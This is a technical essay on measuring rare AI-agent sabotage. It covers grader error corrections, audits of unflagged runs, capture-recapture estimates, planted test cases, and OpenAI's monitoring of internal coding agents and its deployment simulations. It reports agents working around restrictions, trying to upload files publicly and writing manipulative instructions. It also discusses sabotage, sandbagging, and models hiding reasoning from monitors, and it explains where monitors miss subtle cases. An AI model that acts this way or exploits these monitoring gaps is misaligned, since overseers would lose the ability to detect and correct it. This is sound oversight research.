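Suppose a company has a grader label the million agent runs in the running example, 100 of which contain sabotage. The grader recognises 90% of the sabotage runs and wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless runs as sabotage, a tenth of the monitor's false positive rate. It will therefore flag 90 real sabotage runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. The company would measure a sabotage rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate.

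Most of that figure comes from the grader's mistakes. If sabotage doubled, the measured rate would rise only to 0.118%. If a new version of the grader wrongly labelled 0.12% of harmless runs instead of 0.1%, the measured rate would rise to 0.129%, even though the agent had not changed. Real improvements also look smaller than they are. A developer who cut sabotage from 0.1% of runs to 0.01% would see the measured rate fall from 0.19% to 0.109%, a reduction of 43% instead of 90%.

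Missed cases distort the figure much less than false positives do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Pinterest's daily measurements. A grader that misses 10% of violations makes the measured rate at most 10% too low, but false positives can make it any number of times too high. For the grader above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a prevalence of about 1%, and below that the measured rate is too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, as long as it still catches enough violations.

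### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect tests with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the measured rate as the sum of the real cases that the test catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

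Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false positive rate from the measured rate. The denominator is close to the sensitivity when the false positive rate is low, so dividing by it corrects for missed cases.

Suppose that the measured rate is 0.11% and the grader's sensitivity is 90%. The corrected rate depends on the specificity as follows:

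| Specificity | Corrected rate | Sabotage runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.122% | 1,222 |
| 99.95% | 0.067% | 667 |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 111 |
| 99.8% | −0.10% | −1,002 |

A difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity changes the result by a factor of six. Sensitivity matters far less. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the figure in the third row would be about 0.013%.

The negative rate in the last row is impossible, but it shows that the grader's specificity on this traffic is higher than the 99.8% the company measured. A grader with a specificity of 99.8% would wrongly flag about 2,000 runs in a million as dangerous, and this one flagged only 1,100 in total. With so many runs, chance can't explain the gap, so the specificity must be at least 99.89%. The company probably measured 99.8% on harmless runs that were harder to judge than ordinary ones. In a small sample,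 a negative rate can also occur by chance.

Replacing negative estimates with zero can make a later average too high. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the correction overestimated prevalence when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less, largely because the researchers had replaced negative values with zero. A company that tracks sabotage every week should keep the negative values in its records, even if it publishes a zero with an upper limit.

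### How many harmless cases does the correction need?

To choose between the rows of the table, the company has to run the grader on cases it knows are harmless and count the mistakes. With 1,000 such cases, the grader would make no mistakes 61% of the time if its specificity were 99.95%, 37% if it were 99.9% and 14% if it were 99.8%, so a perfect score would not rule out any of these values.

Testing on about 20,000 harmless cases would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a grader that is right on 99.95% of them from one that is right on 99.9%, because we would expect 10 mistakes from the first and 20 from the second. Distinguishing 99.9% from 99.8% takes about 10,000 cases.

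Epidemiologists have had this problem with much more common conditions. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The estimate of the test's specificity came from a study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

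A survey of Santa Clara County, California, had the same weakness in April 2020, when 50 of 3,330 volunteers tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives the measured rate as 1.5%, with an interval of 1.1% to 2.0%. But the test had given 3 false positives in 371 samples known to be negative, so its false positive rate could have been from about 0.2% to 2.3%. Every positive result in the survey might have been false, and nearly all the methods that Cai and colleagues tried gave an interval for the true infection rate that included zero. The survey team later expanded the negative samples to 3,324, of which 16 tested positive. This put the false positive rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%, well below the measured 1.5%.

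The uncertainty about the grader has to go into the interval for the corrected rate. If *m* is the measured rate from *n* outputs, *p* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity measured on *n₁* true cases, and *f* the false positive rate measured on *n₀* harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n* + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n₁* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n₀*] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

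When *p* is tiny, the second term almost vanishes and the third dominates. The table shows the effect for the company's million runs, assuming that it measured the grader's sensitivity on 100 known sabotage runs:

| Labelled harmless cases | Standard error of the corrected count (true count: 100) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,112 |
| 20,000 | 251 |
| 100,000 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 | 51 |
| Specificity known exactly | 37 |

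Even with 20,000 harmless cases, the 95% interval would extend from zero to about 590 sabotage runs. An analyst who treated the measured specificity as exact would report a standard error of 37, which is far too small. Several common methods make this mistake. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four ways to calculate an interval, three of which assume that sensitivity and specificity are known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for uncertainty in both but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Cai and colleagues avoid that approximation by simulating the survey and the validation studies under many possible combinations of the true rates, and keeping every prevalence that could plausibly have produced the data.

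### Do newer corrections for model judges help?

AI researchers call a language model that grades outputs a "judge", and they usually report its raw scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the Rogan-Gladen correction, with an interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. In simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, these 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. The paper also shows how to divide a labelling budget between true and harmless cases. For the grader in our example, the paper's formula gives about 92 harmless cases for every sabotage run.

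In another method, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), people label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error in that sample from the grader's rate on all the other outputs. In a refined version, PPI++, the evaluator takes the rate in the human-labelled sample and adds a weight *λ* times the difference between the grader's rate on the other outputs and its rate in the sample. This is the same as ordinary PPI when *λ* is 1 and uses only the human labels when *λ* is 0.

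Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas also allow us to compare the methods at low prevalence. Suppose people label 20,000 randomly chosen runs and the grader labels another million:

| Method | Standard error per million runs (true count: 100) |
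|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 252 |
| PPI | 227 |
| PPI++ with the best weight (*λ* = 0.08) | 68 |
| Human labels alone | 71 |

The first two methods are much worse than ignoring the grader, and the third is barely better than ignoring it. Eleven in twelve of the grader's positive labels are wrong, so its count is a poor measure of the amount of sabotage. The table overstates how well PPI++ performs, because its weight would have to be chosen using 20,000 human-labelled runs that contain only about two cases of sabotage.

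Lee and colleagues give a general condition for when the Rogan-Gladen correction does better than using the same labels for a purely human estimate. For this grader, the condition requires a prevalence above about one in 720. The lowest rate above zero in their main simulations was 5%, so the good performance they report is for behaviours hundreds of times more common than the sabotage in our example.

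PPI has a further problem if the human-labelled cases are not a random sample. Evaluators of rare behaviours often validate a grader on a set with many true cases, since a random sample would contain hardly any. If half the set were sabotage, unweighted PPI would estimate a rate of 5.1%, about 500 times too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still be right on average, because it uses separate error rates for sabotage and harmless runs. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. The correction requires the grader to have the same error rates on the validation set as in the test.

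That assumption can fail when developers compare models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of using a judge's measured errors on one model's answers to correct another model's score. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When errors differ this much, a shared correction can reverse a comparison, and in one of the biology comparisons it gave high confidence that the less accurate model was better.

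Checking that *J* is high and similar for both models, as Fiedler recommends, is sensible for common outcomes but not enough for rare ones. The grader in our example has a *J* of 0.899. If a new model's writing style raised the grader's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, *J* would fall only to 0.8988, but the old correction would give a sabotage rate of 0.032% for the new model, about three times the true figure. A developer has to compare the false positive rates themselves, and detecting a difference this small takes hundreds of thousands of harmless cases for each model.

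### Checking the cases that the grader flags

People can remove false positives from the count by reading the runs the grader flagged, which takes less work than the corrections above. In the running example, this means reading 1,090 runs and finding 90 real cases. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 100 sabotage runs, with a standard error of about 11. Reading only a random 200 of the flagged runs would give a standard error of about 24. No correction in the tables above is nearly as precise, even with a million labelled harmless cases.

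The sensitivity is still uncertain because nobody has read the unflagged runs, which the next section covers. The estimate also depends on reviewers judging the flagged runs correctly. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the 1,000 false positives, the estimate would rise from 100 to 122.

An error rate of 2% isn't unusual for a person. Dobi and colleagues compared graders with a single trained reviewer, treating policy experts' labels as correct. In one policy area, the false positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower for a majority vote of three reviewers than for the single reviewer, and 2.7 points lower for GPT-5.4. The single reviewer's rate must therefore have been at least 2.7% on those test cases. The cases may have been harder to judge than ordinary content, but the runs that a grader flags are also harder to judge.

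The measured rate also depends on which model does the grading. In the same policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more violations than the single reviewer, but its false positive rate was 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 had a false positive rate 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's but caught 14 points fewer violations. A company that switched graders between two reports could easily mistake the effect of the switch for a trend. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, its staff first run the grader again on the same sample and send the most influential positives to experts.

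### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

The estimates of distress among ChatGPT users that OpenAI announced in October 2025, some of which appeared earlier, are among the few rare rates that an AI company has published from real use:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
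| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(As noted earlier, the two figures for suicide use different definitions.) The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the estimated rate of rare conversations, and that its own estimates "may change materially". In a footnote on precision and recall, it adds that catching a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives, as in screening for a rare disease.

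The announcement doesn't give the accuracy of OpenAI's own system. The measured rate for psychosis or mania was 0.01% of messages. If the system wrongly flagged 0.005% of ordinary messages, about half of the flagged messages would be false positives. If it wrongly flagged 0.01%, almost all of them would be. To tell these two cases apart, OpenAI would need to test the system on about 200,000 messages known to be ordinary.

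The figures for users could be more sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose that a typical user sends 50 messages a week, that the system wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000, and that one flagged message is enough to count the user. Only a tenth of the flagged messages would be false, but about 0.05% of users would have at least one false flag. That is most of the reported 0.07%, or around 400,000 of the 560,000 people. The reported share could also be too low. If the system had no false positives but recognised only half of the affected users, the true share would be 0.14%.

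OpenAI also reports that its clinical experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The experts were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether users were in crisis, so their agreement rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.07%. It is relevant to OpenAI's claim that experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. If there is a right answer and each expert errs independently at the same rate, agreement of 71% to 77% means that each is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time.

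A similar figure for signs of psychosis would need careful reading, because simple agreement is almost always high for rare events. Two people who each flagged 1% of messages at random would agree on 98% of all messages. The useful measure for rare behaviours is how often they agree on the messages that at least one of them flagged, which in this case would be only about one in 200.

To interpret the 0.07%, a reader would need to know the system's sensitivity and false positive rate, the number of cases used to estimate each, and whether OpenAI corrected the published rate for these errors. The announcement omits all of this, along with the sample size, any uncertainty interval, and the rule for turning flagged messages into a count of users. Without these details, the figures support the claim that the system flags signs of distress in a small share of users, which is still a very large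 number of people, but they can't show whether the true share is nearer 0.02% or 0.2%.

Grader mistakes matter much less in OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that language models graded 7.4% of the new model's responses in the mental-health test as unsafe. It too omits the graders' error rates. If the graders' sensitivity were 90%, the corrected rate would be 8.2% with no false positives and 7.2% with a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate would more than account for every figure in the table above.

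### When the definition changes the rate

Some apparent grading mistakes are disagreements about what counts as a violation. At Pinterest, experts usually find that content the grader wrongly flags is borderline under the written policy, and it is rarely harmless in the ordinary sense.

Sabotage has a similar grey area. Suppose that, besides the 100 clear cases, another 1,000 runs in the million are borderline, such as one where the agent disables a failing test and doesn't mention it. Leaving these out gives a rate of one in 10,000, and counting them gives one in 909. Neither rate is a mistake, but if the written rule doesn't cover the borderline cases, the grader will classify them in its own way, and the rate may change whenever the company changes the grader or its instructions.

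The evaluator can reduce this problem by writing the rule before counting, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and by reporting clear and borderline cases separately. If the definition changes, the evaluator can apply the new one to old samples. Pinterest keeps its samples and periodically relabels them for this purpose. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools are still changing.

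### Graders that rely on a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a grader that reads it may recognise sabotage because the model has stated its plan. If a newer model reasons without writing everything down, or controls what it writes, the grader will miss cases it used to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

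A drop in the grader's sensitivity is hard to notice when the behaviour is rare. If the grader in the running example caught only 45% of sabotage runs instead of 90%, the measured rate would fall only from 0.109% to 0.104%. Reviewers who read every flagged run would find 45 real cases. If they still assumed 90% sensitivity, they would report 50 sabotage runs instead of 100, and sabotage would seem to have halved.

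Evaluators therefore need to measure the grader's sensitivity again for each new model, using known cases of the behaviour, and check how much it drops when the grader can't see the model's reasoning. UK AISI did part of this when it looked for cheating in its own tests. It adjusted its monitor several times to reduce false positives, used examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed, and described the resulting rates as lower bounds. The rates are lower bounds only if the remaining false positives are fewer than the missed cases, a condition that is hard to meet when the behaviour is very rare.

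## How can the cases a monitor misses be counted?

Reviewers who read all 10,089 alarms in the running example will find the 90 sabotage runs among them, so the company can calculate the monitor's precision. To calculate its sensitivity, the company also needs the number of sabotage runs that set off no alarm. Ten such runs are scattered among 989,911 that nobody has a reason to open. If the monitor had missed 600 instead, the alarms would be the same, but its sensitivity would be 13% rather than 90%.

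### Why checking only alarms inflates sensitivity

A company usually learns of a few missed cases by accident. Suppose customers complain about two of the ten missed runs. The company then knows of 92 sabotage runs, 90 of which the monitor flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 98%. It would calculate the same 98% if the monitor had missed 600 runs and customers had complained about two of them.

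Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented programme that scans 500 people for cancer and offers some of them a biopsy:

| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
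|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction scales each row up to its full size, as in the last column. The corrected figure is 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

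The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy are typical of others with the same scan result. A company that reviewed unflagged runs only after complaints would break this assumption, because runs that drew complaints contain far more sabotage than the rest. Applying their sabotage rate to all unflagged runs would greatly exaggerate the number of misses.

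Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two people. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed cancer would have lowered to 70%.

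### Labels in fraud detection

Banks' fraud data has this bias because investigators mostly check the most suspicious transactions. Banks rely on customers to report other frauds, but *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely read their statements.

Bank customers can detect fraud independently of the bank's software because stolen money appears on their statements. AI developers may lack this second check, since sabotage by an agent might leave nothing that a customer would notice.

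Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that records of this kind are not enough to determine how risky an automatic decision is. The payments a bank has just approved automatically could all be honest or all be fraudulent, and its records today would be the same, because it doesn't know the outcomes yet. Deng proposes auditing cases chosen at random with a known probability, and stating in advance how much the risk could have changed since the audit.

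The staff who review alarms also do the audits. In Deng's tests on three public datasets, which assumed that the risk did not change, the bank could automate between 67% and 84% of decisions, but people still had to review between 24% and 46% of cases. Too few audits delayed the evidence needed to automate, while too many added more work than they saved.

### Auditing runs that set off no alarm

An AI company can do the same by having people read a random sample of unflagged runs, but the sample has to be very large. If the company reads 5,000 of the 989,911 unflagged runs, there is a 95% chance that it finds none of the ten missed cases. By the rule of three, finding none is still consistent with as many as about 590 missed cases, so the monitor's sensitivity could be 90% or as low as 13%.

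Larger audits narrow the range slowly:

| Unflagged runs read | Chance of finding none of the ten misses | Most misses that a clean audit allows | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 590 | 13% |
| 20,000 | 82% | 147 | 38% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 58 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 34% | 28 | 76% |

Reading 5,000 runs at five minutes each would take about 420 hours, half as long as reading all the alarms. Reading 50,000 would take one person about two years.

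If the audit of 5,000 finds a case, that case represents 198 others, and the estimated sensitivity drops to 31%, with an interval from about 8% to 95%. The company would learn that its monitor misses some sabotage, and perhaps what kind, but it would learn very little about how much the monitor misses.

Epidemiologists get more from an audit by adding it to the cases they already know about. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call the random sample an *anchor stream*. The other source of cases can be as unrepresentative as it likes. If *ψ* is the share of the population in the random sample, a simple version of the estimate is

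total cases = cases the monitor found + (cases only the audit found ÷ *ψ*)

Suppose the company reads every alarm and a random 5% of all runs. Each missed case found in the sample then counts as 20 missed cases. The estimated total has a standard error of about 14, compared with 44 for an estimate from the random sample alone. The error is smaller because chance affects only the count of the ten missed cases, not the 90 that the monitor caught.

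Doerfler and colleagues apply their method to breast cancer patients in Atlanta, combining hospitals' reports of recurrence with a random sample of 200 medical records. A sample that small is useful only when the event is fairly common. A random sample of 200 unflagged runs would have a 0.2% chance of including any of the ten missed cases.

According to *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), the selection of such a sample must not influence the other source or be influenced by it, almost everyone selected must be available for testing, and the test must make no mistakes, though this last condition could be relaxed. For agent runs, the second condition fails if some logs are missing or some customers don't allow staff to read theirs.

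The condition about mistakes is the hardest to meet. If auditors wrongly labelled one harmless run in 10,000 as sabotage, an audit of 50,000 unflagged runs would produce about five false cases, which the formula would scale up to about 100 misses. Experts should therefore check every case an audit finds. Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. If auditors overlook half of the sabotage they read, they will find only half of the misses in their sample, and after an audit that finds none, the true upper limit will be twice the calculated one.

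A company might save time by having a second language model read the unflagged runs and showing people only the runs it picks out. This is worth doing, but it isn't an audit, because the cases that both models miss are still not counted.

### Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many animals they never saw. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same method with two lists of patients instead of two catches.

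Suppose one detector finds 60 sabotage runs and another finds 50, with 40 in common. The second detector found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If it also finds two-thirds of all sabotage, its 50 cases imply a total of 75:

total = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*. The detectors found 70 different runs between them, so it implies that both missed five. *Hepatitis A surveillance* divides each source's count by the estimated total to get its sensitivity, which here would be 80% for the first detector and 67% for the second. The study uses Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces the bias in small samples. For these numbers it also gives about 75, with a 95% interval from 69 to 81. (The lower end is impossible, since 70 cases are already known.)

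The estimate assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that a case one of them has found is no easier for the other to find. In practice some sabotage is easier for any detector to recognise. For example, there might be 75 careless cases, which the detectors catch independently at the rates above, and 100 subtle ones that neither catches. The detectors would still find 60 and 50 cases, with 40 in common, so the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 175 and the first detector's sensitivity would be 34% instead of 80%.

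In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show that models can fit the observed cases equally well yet give arbitrarily different totals, so more data of the same kind would not reveal a wrong total. They conclude that researchers should not publish an estimate unless they can justify an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones.

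A less drastic response is to show how the total changes with the assumption. The odds ratio between two detectors measures how much the odds that one catches a case go up when the other has caught it. With independent detectors it is 1. The number of cases that both miss is the odds ratio multiplied by 20 × 10 ÷ 40, where 20 and 10 are the numbers of cases that only one detector found:

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Sensitivity of the first detector |
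|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 5 | 75 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 75% |
| 5 | 25 | 95 | 63% |
| 10 | 50 | 120 | 50% |
| 20 | 100 | 170 | 35% |

Disease registers often have an odds ratio above 1. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. It recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between two sources can't be detected from those two alone, but it found only one study that had used three. A third source still doesn't help count cases that none of the sources can detect.

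False alarms cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If each detector's list also contained 20 harmless runs that the other detector had not flagged, the estimate would be 80 × 70 ÷ 40, or 140. Reviewers have to remove the false alarms before anyone compares the lists.

### A test of capture-recapture on AI agents

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tried the method on a related problem where the answer was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while outages interrupted its logging. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log. Theodoro estimated the total by comparing the logs with the state the agents left the system in.

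The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.) But when the estimate used only two logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. That estimate was too low by 54 actions on average.

A source that failed for other reasons made the difference, but even that wasn't always enough. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval was hardly any wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time. Nothing in the estimate revealed the problem, so Theodoro advises using the system's design to check whether the conditions hold.

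Theodoro also calculated intervals that allowed for an odds ratio of up to 1.5, and these contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs. That limit was chosen after the results were known, and it suits records lost in an outage. Two language models reading the same transcript could easily have a much higher odds ratio, because they may have learned to recognise the same signs.

A second detector should therefore use different evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one at OpenAI that starts from users' reactions. Language models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. This is a weak signal for finding any one case, but it can lead to failures that a monitor of ChatGPT's replies would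 miss. It would be little use for detecting sabotage that the user never notices.

### Planting known cases

Developers can create their own test cases instead of searching for unknown ones. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic both write transcripts that contain harmful actions and check whether their monitors flag them.

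Planting known cases and counting how many the monitor flags takes far less work than auditing unflagged runs. If the monitor flags 180 of 200 planted cases, its sensitivity to them is 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. An audit would have to cover hundreds of thousands of unflagged runs to be as precise.

But the figure applies only to cases like the planted ones. If the monitor's 90 real catches are all of the planted kinds, they imply about 100 real cases of those kinds. They provide no evidence about other kinds, of which there could be none or a thousand. Comparing the planted cases with real ones that the monitor caught helps check whether the planted cases are realistic, but it leaves out the real cases that the monitor missed, which matter most here.

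A monitor's flag rate can overstate how many cases a company catches. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those get past later filters to a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of what they see, the company catches only about 50% of the planted cases. GovAI recommends publishing the share of cases that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

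### Combining the evidence into a range

The three methods fail in different ways, so a company should use them together but not average their results. Suppose it has collected the following evidence about the monitor in the running example, which caught 90 sabotage runs:

| Evidence | Result | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | No sabotage in 50,000 unflagged runs | At least 61% | Auditors may overlook cases |
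| Second detector | Found 50 cases, 45 of which the monitor had flagged | 90% if independent, 62% if the odds ratio is 10 | Both may miss the same cases |
| Planted cases | The monitor flagged 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | Real cases may be different |

The audit sets the lower end of the sensitivity range, because it is the only method that could find a kind of sabotage that nobody had thought of and no detector recognises. The upper end comes from the five cases that only the second detector found. The monitor certainly missed these, so at least 95 runs contained sabotage and the monitor caught at most 95% of them. The company can report a sensitivity between 61% and 95%, and separately report the 90% for planted cases with a description of what it planted. The same evidence implies that between 95 and 148 runs contained sabotage.

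If the company had audited only 5,000 runs, the range would be 13% to 95%. The planted cases and the second detector agree on 90%, but that is weak support for publishing the 90% alone, because both could be missing the same subtle cases.

Sometimes the methods will give conflicting estimates. If the audit found three sabotage runs in 50,000, that would imply about 59 misses, far more than the planted cases suggest. The most likely explanations are that the auditors made mistakes or that the planted cases were too easy. After ruling out mistakes, the company should use the audit's estimate and model its next planted cases on the three runs.

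### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic afterwards, including their reasoning and every action they took. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local set-ups. The system graded alerts by severity and passed the more serious ones to people for review within 30 minutes.

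The monitor found agents working around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and writing instructions meant to manipulate users. OpenAI said that its models could be too eager to get past obstacles to a task, but that it had seen no sign of motives beyond the task. It had detected no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

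OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed. Its main evidence on this was that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In capture-recapture terms, employees are the second detector. If they report 12 cases and the monitor has flagged all 12, the formula puts the monitor's sensitivity at 100%, however many subtle cases both have missed.

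A member of OpenAI's staff later said that several monitors, including older models, read each run. Comparing their results would show some of the cases that the main monitor misses. But models from one company, reading the same transcripts, are likely to miss many of the same cases, so an estimate of the number of missed cases based on the overlap in their results would probably be too low.

The monitor read 99.9% of traffic, which is a strength, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the misbehaviour it caught. The unread 0.1% isn't negligible either, since it would be 20,000 runs out of 20 million.

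How much we can learn from finding no sabotage depends almost entirely on the combined sensitivity of the monitor and its reviewers, which is unknown. If they caught 90% of sabotage, finding none would be hard to reconcile with more than one case in the monitored traffic. If they caught 10%, there could have been 28 cases, and if they caught 1%, nearly 300.

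## Do rates measured before release predict rates in use?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before there is any real use to audit, so it relies on a rate measured in tests. That rate can be very precise and still be wrong for real use.

In the running example, a tenth of the runs had administrator access, and those runs contained 60 of the 100 cases of sabotage. Suppose the company measured this in a million realistic test runs, but half of its customers' runs have administrator access. The model sabotages each kind of run at the same rate as before, but the overall rate rises from 100 to about 322 per million. This is far outside the test's confidence interval of 80 to 120 per million, because the interval accounted only for random variation in sampling from the original mix of runs.

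Statisticians call this *distribution shift*. If the company knows the new mix, it can reweight its test results, as it would with a stratified sample. But it can't reweight for tools that didn't exist when it ran the test, or for uses of the model that people discovered later.

The rate in use also changes while the model stays the same. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and its successor. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

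Separately, a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. If a model misbehaves selectively, the formulas for independent trials no longer apply.

### Replaying old conversations

The most thorough published attempt to forecast rates in use is OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, the replaying of ChatGPT conversations mentioned in the first section. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that a grader labels as misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels the model's replies to users, and comparing the two shares shows how far off the forecast was.

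Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content, inventing facts and lying about the results of a tool. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The sample of real use left out business customers, the coding agent, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses anything that develops as the user responds to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

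Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair. But the grader's false positives add about the same amount to both rates, so when a behaviour is rare, a forecast that is off by a factor of five can look only slightly wrong.

### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

The first comparison was with OpenAI's difficult prompts, a stress test built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

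Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had passed all the difficult prompts on this topic, so they could not predict any change, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without extremism, the simulation would be right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right on 20 and the difficult prompts on 16. The simulation did better in every comparison, but its 92% score comes from few cases, only four of which involved GPT-5.4.

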